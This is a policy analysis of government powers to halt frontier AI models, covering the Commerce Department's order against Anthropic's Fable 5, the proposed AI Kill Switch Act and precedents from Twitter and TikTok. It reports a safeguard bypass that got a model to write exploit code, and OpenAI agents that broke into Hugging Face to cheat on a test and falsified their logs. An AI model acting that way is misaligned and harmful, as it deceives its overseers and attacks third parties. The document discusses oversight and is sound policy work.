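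Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

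At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firms HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), and Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), put the time to comply at about 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

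The two sides disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter against the order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

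Anthropic tested its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But it reports that CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department therefore seems to have blocked a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

Lutnick's letter gave a reason that had little to do with the bypass. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. He did not explain what those users might do with the models.

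On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026), so for a few days the only version in use was the one with fewer safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

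In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

In its withdrawal letter, the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and guarantees no process. The emergency order therefore left the department with something close to a standing right to halt Anthropic's models. Almost any event could meet the conditions for using that right, and the next commerce secretary will inherit it.

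### An export rule used as an off-switch

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

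Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that the letter cited, and neither fits well. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet Lutnick's order applied to the citizens of every foreign country. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of the House asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process set out in the same part of the statute.

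A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as an export at all. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

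The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Foreign users could extract some of Fable 5's abilities this way without access to its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because the regulations exclude compiled software from the same rule, even though engineers can, with effort, recover source code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, suggests that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. That theory would better support blocking those answers than blocking the whole model.

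The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

Because Lutnick used a power over exports, the order did not match the danger it was meant to address. Americans, including criminals, could legally have gone on using Fable 5. Had Anthropic verified its users' nationality, it could have complied and kept the model running in the United States, so a developer with stricter identity checks could avoid a worldwide shutdown. The order also barred some of the researchers who might have fixed the flaw, as Rozenshtein notes, while leaving American staff free to train the next model.

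The power was quick, though, and few regulators could have acted as fast. A right to halt has to work within hours if a model is doing damage. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls it "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Lutnick could act on a Friday evening because he did not have to publish evidence, hear Anthropic's side or meet any test of how dangerous a model must be. In August, a group of senators asked the administration what standards it applied and how a company could challenge a restriction.

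### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23. The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a draft dated July 13. The draft gives the shutdown power to the secretary of homeland security, who would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

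The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would have to update these definitions every year, which would help the law keep up with the technology but also let each new administration change whom the law covers.

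Read literally, the revenue test could leave out the newest models, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The department could solve this by counting a company's revenue from all its covered systems, but the text refers only to revenue from "such technology".

Each company would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The text does not itself make these milder measures compulsory, although the Turkish news agency Anadolu describes them that way. None of the four required abilities concerns training, which California's panel wants officials to be able to stop.

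The secretary could issue an order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
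- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Under the bill's text, a credible risk would not be enough for an order; an incident must already have happened. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as applying to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The requirement matters less than it might seem, because three of the four kinds of incident can occur before anyone gets hurt.

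An order must be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary might begin by suspending a few accounts. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. At other times it could investigate and subpoena documents or testimony, but the text does not require anyone to test a shutdown switch before an emergency.

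A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order within 60 days. The bill does not provide for the order to expire, so a shutdown could outlast the danger unless the secretary lifted it or the court struck it down.

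Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose more by shutting it down than by paying the fines. This is another case of Patell and Guest's power shift problem. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which is a greater threat because a company that ignores a judge risks contempt. But a company could more easily avoid penalties through the bill's exception for technical defects, which excuses violations if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose switch failed in an emergency could arguably take a month to repair it without breaking the law.

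### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The July 13 stamp shows that drafting had begun before OpenAI's disclosure, which may be why the bill is so poorly suited to the breach.

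OpenAI would almost certainly qualify as a covered company, since it sells access to very expensive models. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers, but the other was an unreleased prototype. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, so a developer could keep its most capable model outside the law as long as it used the model only internally.

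The agents' conduct matches two of the four kinds of incident. They falsified their activity logs, which looks like concealing actions from a monitoring mechanism. They also attacked another company to cheat on a test, which OpenAI had not intended. If a customer's agents had done the same things in ordinary use, the secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop them.

But a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a cybersecurity evaluation. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's computers were clearly not a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI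 Kill Switch Bill* (2026) both suggest the bill might not cover the breach.

The exclusion is useful because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and a developer that had to report every instance as an incident might test less. Congress could keep this benefit while limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

Even without the exclusion, the law might have worked too slowly. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Counting from OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21, the report would have been due on August 5, long after the agents' activity involving Hugging Face had ended.

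### False security, lost business and the bill's prospects

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the law to stop a cyber intrusion as it happened. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. The breach supports his first point. The second holds only if companies would otherwise do more, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, doubts they would. He told Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down at all (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Requiring a working switch is useful even if the secretary never orders anyone to use it, because the company can use it too.

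Thierer's other main objection is that regulation would put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. He compares AI with commercial drones, a market that lengthy American approvals left to China. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by the former export official William Reinsch, gives a longer list of technologies, including night vision equipment and communications satellites, for which strict controls encouraged foreign buyers to seek other suppliers. Moran replies that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", with humans able to control it.

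These precedents are a better argument against the June order than against the bill. The bill would not require companies to get permission before releasing a model or selling it abroad, and its thresholds exempt small developers. A foreign customer worried about losing access overnight might prefer an American supplier that officials could shut down only after a defined incident. But that advantage is limited because the bill would not remove the Commerce Department's power to send another letter.

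On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, before the new Congress takes over on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus in November, and their party will control the House from January, so he should have more influence over which bills get a vote. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing and audits, which could absorb this one or compete with it.

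The Senate and President Trump would still have to agree to the bill. Trump's June order on AI testing explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing, although his administration showed ten days later that it was willing to stop a model. The White House might prefer the current arrangement, because the bill would replace a letter with a formal determination, a report to Congress and review by judges.

### Constitutional and administrative limits

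An emergency shutdown is easier to defend in court than a rule that every model needs approval before release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports approval rules as policy and examines how they would fare under American law.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment's protection of speech to cover the algorithms behind a model and the text that people produce with it, but probably not the weights. A requirement to get official permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which courts treat with suspicion. They think judges would still accept approval rules for models if the procedure had adequate safeguards. A system for classifying AI research would be much harder to justify, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

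One of Mark and Scher's precedents also involved export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written the encryption program Snuffle, challenged a rule that required an export licence to share it. A federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech. They say the appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which instructs a machine. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so developers still do not know how far the protection extends. A court might well see a running model as closer to object code.

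Administrative law is the bigger obstacle, in their view. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political importance, so it could not safely base an AI licensing system on old statutes. The same doctrine would have been a natural argument against Lutnick's order, which applied an export law to a product that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. The AI Kill Switch Act would largely solve this problem for emergency shutdowns by giving the secretary explicit authority.

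The AI Kill Switch Act would not solve the problem of slow rulemaking. Mark and Scher warn that the usual public comment process for new rules may be too slow for AI. The bill gives the department 90 days to write its first rules. If the department missed that deadline, or a court threw out rushed rules, companies might have no detailed shutdown duties for months.

The Constitution also requires the government to follow a fair process before taking away something a company is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider this a small problem for approval rules, since a developer waiting for permission has little the government could take away. They advise legislators to specify when a developer's entitlement begins. Anthropic was in a stronger position in June than a developer awaiting approval because it was already selling Fable 5. The bill offers such a company a quick appeal, but only after the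 shutdown and to the official who ordered it.

### A power that belongs to the president

The secretary of homeland security and the director of CISA both serve at the president's pleasure. The bill provides that the secretary "may" issue an order, so a president who opposed regulation could leave the power unused without breaking the law.

A later president could also abuse it. Thierer calls a government kill switch over any information system "extraordinarily dangerous" in the wrong hands, and *Reason* notes that a 2010 proposal for an emergency power over the internet failed partly because of such fears. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use on American AI companies whenever someone finds a vulnerability.

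The June order gave grounds for this fear. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the two were still in litigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, as Rozenshtein notes. But officials had a report from one of Anthropic's investors, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had addressed it. Outsiders can't tell whether Lutnick acted from spite, caution or both, because he never had to justify the order against a published standard.

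Lieu argues that his bill would give the government "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The process would help, because a secretary would have to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But the department would have no means of shutting down a model itself, so the company would have to carry out the order.

But the triggers would not restrain a hostile secretary much. Concealment and the pursuit of an unintended goal count even if they cause no harm, and AI agents do both often enough that a determined official could probably find an example at any large developer. The secretary could then act against a company that had criticised the president and overlook the same behaviour at a friendlier one. Judges might eventually find the order disproportionate, but the company could lose months of sales first.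 And if the bill's conditions proved too strict, the president could turn to the Commerce Department instead.

Moving the power to an independent agency would probably not solve this, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could dismiss that agency's members at will. Congress could instead leave the shutdown order to the secretary and have a panel of technical experts investigate incidents and publish its conclusions. Because the panel would only advise, Congress might be able to protect its members from dismissal under the exception that *Slaughter* left for bodies without executive power. If the panel could veto an order, however, a court might decide that it was exercising executive power. The law could require the secretary to obtain the panel's findings before ordering a long shutdown, and to explain publicly any decision to ignore a warning. Amodei's June proposal, which had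 similar aims, relied on third-party assessments and called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Federal judges are the best-protected officials left, since a president cannot dismiss them. Congress could let the secretary alone issue an order lasting two weeks and require a judge's approval to extend it. That would preserve the speed of the June order and limit the damage from a vindictive one. Judicial approval would not help if the president refused to act, because a judge could extend only an order the secretary had issued.

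## Two tested precedents: Twitter's privacy order and the TikTok law

No unwilling official or hostile owner has yet tested the power that the AI Kill Switch Act would create, but two older rights over technology companies have already been through a change of leadership. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a privacy order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the right to inspect how the company protected its users' data. Musk tried to get the order lifted in court and failed. A law that could shut down TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, took effect the day before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump declined to enforce it, and no court required him to.

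### What Twitter agreed to

The FTC's right came from a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts continuing duties, usually without admitting fault. The FTC can seek penalties if the company breaks those duties. Twitter accepted its first such order in 2011, after hackers got into its systems. The order barred it for 20 years from misleading users about how well it protected their data. An independent auditor also had to assess its security every other year for ten years, according to Southwest Ledger's *X Corp. wants FTC to set aside settlement order with Twitter*.

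In May 2022 the government alleged that Twitter had broken that order. From 2013 to 2019 the company had collected phone numbers and email addresses to secure people's accounts, but had also used them to target advertising. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a stricter order, which the privacy group EPIC says runs until 2042.

Musk later merged Twitter into X Corp., whose *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) reproduces the 2022 order. Within 14 days of a written request, the company must hand over records, answer questions under oath and produce people for depositions. No judge has to approve the request. FTC staff can also interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk, and can pose as customers. If the government sues over a violation, the order's 20-year term normally restarts.

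An outside assessor reviews the company's privacy and security programme after the first year and then every two years. The company proposes the assessor and pays the fees, but an FTC official can reject the choice. The assessor cannot base its findings mainly on what managers say, or withhold documents about compliance from the FTC by calling them trade secrets. This gives the assessor a stronger position than METR has at Anthropic, where the company can require some redactions and does not give METR access to its models' architecture. Twitter's order sends the sensitive material to a regulator, not the public, which probably makes such a rule easier for a company to accept.

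The order contains no right to halt. Twitter had to review the privacy risks of a new product before launching it, but it wrote the review itself and did not need the FTC's approval.

### Musk's first month

Musk agreed to buy Twitter a month before the FTC issued the 2022 order, and completed the purchase on October 27. The order covered Twitter's "successors and assigns", so it still applied under his ownership. The company had until November 22 to put its new privacy and security programme in place. Its chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned on November 9, and its chief privacy officer the next day. It already had no general counsel, and Musk was its only director.

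Half of Twitter's staff had left within weeks of Musk's purchase, according to the US Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). The department also said that the company had rushed out a new version of a product at Musk's urging and withdrawn it within days. The order remained legally in force after the sale, but the people who knew how to comply with it were leaving.

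The *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) recounts that Twitter had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to carry out the first assessment, with work on site due to start in January 2023. In December 2022 Twitter told the firm that it lacked the staff to help it begin. In February it offered a start date of March 15, which left about ten weeks of the assessment period. Ernst & Young doubted that it could test everything in time, or that Twitter would still have an executive able to vouch for the programme, and it resigned that month without producing a report. Twitter's lack of staff to cooperate had the same effect as refusing the assessor entry.

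The assessor was also under pressure from the regulator. David Roque, the Ernst & Young partner in charge, testified that before the work began he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome." He said FTC staff had conveyed that they expected him to find deficiencies. The FTC's power to approve the assessor protects against a firm that is too friendly to the company, but it also gives the firm a reason to please the FTC.

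FTI Consulting replaced Ernst & Young. X Corp. says FTI found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025, although much of the supporting detail is redacted in the public version of X Corp.'s petition.

The FTC responded to the turmoil by sending Twitter 17 demand letters after the sale, with more than 200 separate demands. It had sent three letters in the five months before the sale. In one of the later letters, the FTC asked for the names of all journalists to whom the company had given access to internal files. The request may have had a privacy purpose, since such files can contain users' data, but a company would understandably find it alarming. The FTC also wanted to question Musk under oath.

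### The 2023 ruling

In July 2023 the company asked a federal court in San Francisco to end or change the order and to stop Musk's deposition. Fortune (2023) quotes its request that the judge "rein in an investigation that has spiraled out of control". The government replied that radical changes at the company had prompted the questions. According to Axios' *DOJ* (2023), the government also claimed that Musk had at times directed employees in ways that may have endangered data security.

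The government also made a procedural argument, which proved decisive. In the 2022 settlement, a court order imposed the $150 million penalty and required Twitter to consent to new terms, while a separate FTC administrative order contained the continuing duties. The Justice Department argued that, under the FTC's statute, a company that wants to end an FTC order must ask the commission first.

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ruled in November that the court "lacks the power" to relieve X of the FTC's order, according to Insurance Journal (2023). He also declined to block Musk's deposition. Musk might therefore have to cooperate with the investigators, according to Fung's *Elon Musk and X can't escape government oversight, judge rules*.

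The FTC's victory was narrow. Hixson left the company bound by the order because the power to release it lay with the commission, so he did not have to decide whether the order was still fair. For the company, this was almost a final defeat in 2023, since the commission was sending the letters. But a commission with different members could release the company.

### A friendlier commission

By the end of 2025 the FTC had two members, both Republicans. *Trump v. Slaughter* now lets the president dismiss them at will. Rebecca Slaughter, whose dismissal led to that case, was a commissioner when the FTC issued the 2022 order.

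According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the FTC to review all its orders and, where appropriate, to seek to change or end any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the commission cancelled an order, then about a year old, against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could generate fake product reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the commission cited the plan and also found that the original complaint had failed to show a violation of the law.

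X Corp. filed its own petition on May 15, 2026. It mainly argues that the order binds "a company that no longer exists", because everyone responsible for the original failures has left. Those same departures were the reason the FTC was worried in 2022. The company cites a 1995 decision in which the FTC released the publisher of DC Comics from an old order after a change of ownership. If the FTC accepts the comparison, the buyer of an AI company could replace the managers who had signed a consent order and then ask for release because they were gone.

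X Corp.'s complaint about the cost of the order is weaker than it looks. The company says it has spent nearly $17 million on the order since 2022 and that the work takes engineers away from AI. Its head of privacy puts legal and auditing fees at $15.6 million and staff time at 13,000 hours. That averages 3,250 hours a year over four years, or between one and two full-time employees.

The company has better arguments too. In January 2026, in a suit brought by users, a California appeals court held that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the use of contact details for advertising. That undercuts the FTC's original complaint, though the state's supreme court has agreed to review part of the case. Twenty years is also a long time in technology. *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, by Kelley Drye, a law firm that filed a comment on the petition, proposes a default limit of ten years and warns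 that long orders can lock companies into outdated methods of compliance.

The FTC (2026) asked for public comments in June. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) argues in *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a company should not escape its duties by changing its name. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) raises the nonconsensual content that Musk's AI model, Grok, generated. A coalition of 12 states led by Iowa supports the company, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026).

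The commission does not appear to have ruled on the petition since then. At a minimum, X Corp. wants the order to end by December 31, 2026, before it has to pay for most of another assessment. The order has outlasted the change of owner and, so far, the change of president. It is harder to know how much the FTC still uses it. The abuses X Corp. alleges all date from the Biden years, which may mean the present commission has asked the company for very little.

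### TikTok's shutdown clause

The US government nearly obtained a contractual right to halt TikTok. Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 because officials feared China could make the app's owner, ByteDance, hand over Americans' data or manipulate what they saw, but courts blocked the ban. The Biden administration then negotiated with ByteDance through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses.

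ByteDance submitted a draft agreement in August 2022. Under it, a separate American subsidiary, with directors acceptable to the government, would control US users' data. The software company Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, and independent monitors would check compliance. The draft also included what TikTok called a "shut-down option", which would let the government suspend the service in the United States if the company broke certain terms.

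The Biden administration decided that the safeguards were not enough, and in 2023 told ByteDance to sell. Its officials later said in court that some data would still have reached China and that ByteDance would have kept some control over the app. They also doubted that they could detect a breach, because TikTok's code ran to about two billion lines and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. They did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. TikTok objected that officials had stopped negotiating seriously and that it had already spent more than $2 billion on the safeguards.

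The officials' doubts also apply to AI. A right to halt that depends on a breach is of little use if its holder cannot tell whether a breach has happened. Frontier models may be even harder to check than TikTok's code, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights.

### The law Trump did not enforce

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If it missed the deadline, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app, and American companies could no longer host it. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and backed by binding agreements.

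The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user who kept access because of the violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion.

Congress aimed this threat at companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle, which had far more to lose than they could earn from TikTok. The government could also shut the service down without ByteDance's cooperation. The law therefore largely avoided Patell and Guest's power shift problem, in which a penalty becomes too small to deter a violation.

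The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025. It took effect two days later, and TikTok briefly went dark for American users. On January 20 Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. Congress had allowed an extension if the president certified that a sale was under way, but Trump had not done so. He renewed the instruction in April, in June and twice in September.

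Even after his order, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. They had reason to be cautious, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty and a later attorney general might have done so. In letters to technology companies that became public that July, Bondi declared that the recipients had not violated the law and that the Justice Department was "irrevocably" giving up any claims against them for the period.

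These letters were also an attempt to bind a successor, in this case to leave a power unused. Nobody knows whether they would hold. An attorney general cannot repeal a statute by letter, but a judge might well think it unfair to fine a company that had relied on a written official assurance.

The standoff ended on January 22, 2026, when a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law treats an app as under foreign control. Trump had already declared the plan a valid sale, a decision the law left to the president. Critics doubted that the sale was valid because ByteDance would license its recommendation algorithm to the venture, and the law forbids continued cooperation over such an algorithm.

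So the law had an effect. ByteDance might never have given up majority ownership without it. But the sale came a year late and on terms that satisfied the president, who had not been in office when Congress passed the law. Congress had no practical way to enforce its deadline.

### Why nobody could make the government act

X Corp. asked a court to remove a duty that already bound it, so the duty stayed in place when the judge declined. An opponent of Trump's TikTok policy would have had to ask a judge to make the government act, and if the judge declined, TikTok would have carried on as before.

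Such an opponent would first need standing, which in federal court means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that a private citizen generally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else. It applied the same principle to states in *United States v. Texas* (2023), when Texas and Louisiana tried to force the Biden administration to arrest more immigrants. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue when the executive ignores their votes.

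TikTok's competitors probably had the best claim, since Meta or Snap could have argued that TikTok was taking advertising revenue it could not lawfully earn. But both companies had other business before the administration and would have risked its goodwill by suing the president over a compromise he favoured.

A challenger with standing would then have faced the doctrine of enforcement discretion, which lets officials choose which violations to pursue. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, partly because an agency has limited resources and knows best how to use them.

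That presumption has limits. The Court left open review where an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory duties, and in the *Texas* case it suggested that complete abandonment might also affect standing. Under the TikTok law, the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and pursue those she finds, although courts often read such language as leaving room for discretion. Bondi's letters were even more open to legal challenge because they told companies in advance that they could do what the statute forbids. That looks more like suspending the law than using discretion over which cases to bring, and in 1838 the Supreme Court rejected a presidential power to suspend laws.

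No court ordered the attorney general to enforce the law before the joint venture took over. Tony Tan, a software engineer and Google shareholder, sued the Justice Department under freedom of information law. His suit made Bondi's letters public, but it could not make her enforce the TikTok law.

A statute on AI could avoid part of this problem by letting someone other than the attorney general sue the company. A state, or a hospital whose network an AI agent had attacked, could then ask a judge to halt the model without first forcing the executive to act. The plaintiff would still have to show an injury to get into federal court, which might be impossible before the model had done any damage. Congress could also require companies to hold a licence that expired every year, so that a president who wanted to help a company would have to renew its licence openly instead of doing nothing. But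 an administration could then punish a company by failing to act on its renewal.

### A slower kind of danger

Neither case involved an emergency that required a response within hours. The FTC's order gives X Corp. 14 days to produce records and requires assessments every two years. The TikTok law gave ByteDance 270 days to find a buyer. The court took four months to rule that X Corp. had gone to the wrong forum, and the delay did not obviously harm users. By contrast, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes in June 2026.

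The difference affects the politics as well as the procedure. Trump could leave the TikTok law unenforced for a year partly because the danger was speculative and mostly invisible, while 170 million people would have noticed the ban. A president who ignored an AI system that was shutting down hospitals would face pressure to act, so the TikTok case may overstate the risk of non-enforcement in an obvious catastrophe. It is a better guide to the period before a catastrophe, when an inspector has reported a worrying result, nothing has gone wrong yet, and hundreds of millions of people are using the product.

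## State audit laws and the threat of federal preemption

Three states require frontier developers to explain how they manage the most severe risks. One of them, Illinois, will also require outside audits from 2028. None of the three laws lets a state official order a developer to stop, and Congress could preempt the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and any modified versions it controlled. The bill also required yearly outside audits. The developer would have decided when to shut down, though the attorney general could have sought a court order against a company that broke the law. Governor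 Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even when they weren't used for anything risky.

### What the states kept

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped both the shutdown requirement and the audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law requires no outside inspection, so the state depends on what the companies report. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

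The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

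Illinois's SB 315 uses the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds an outside auditor, which the other two lack. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The act sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, but LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists no power to halt a model. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

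Developers write the frameworks they are audited against, so a compliance audit is only as demanding as the developer's framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lacks the promise to stop at the critical level. If OpenAI used that framework in Illinois, it could continue past that level and still pass this part of the audit.

California legislators have also tried to regulate the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that lost its certificate would have been easier to sue, but it could have kept selling the model. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct.

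### New people in the same offices

A new governor cannot repeal any of these laws without the legislature. But governors appoint the heads of the agencies that oversee developers or receive their reports, and an uninterested agency head could ignore the reports. Illinois has some protection against this because its attorney general, whom voters elect separately, also receives the incident reports.

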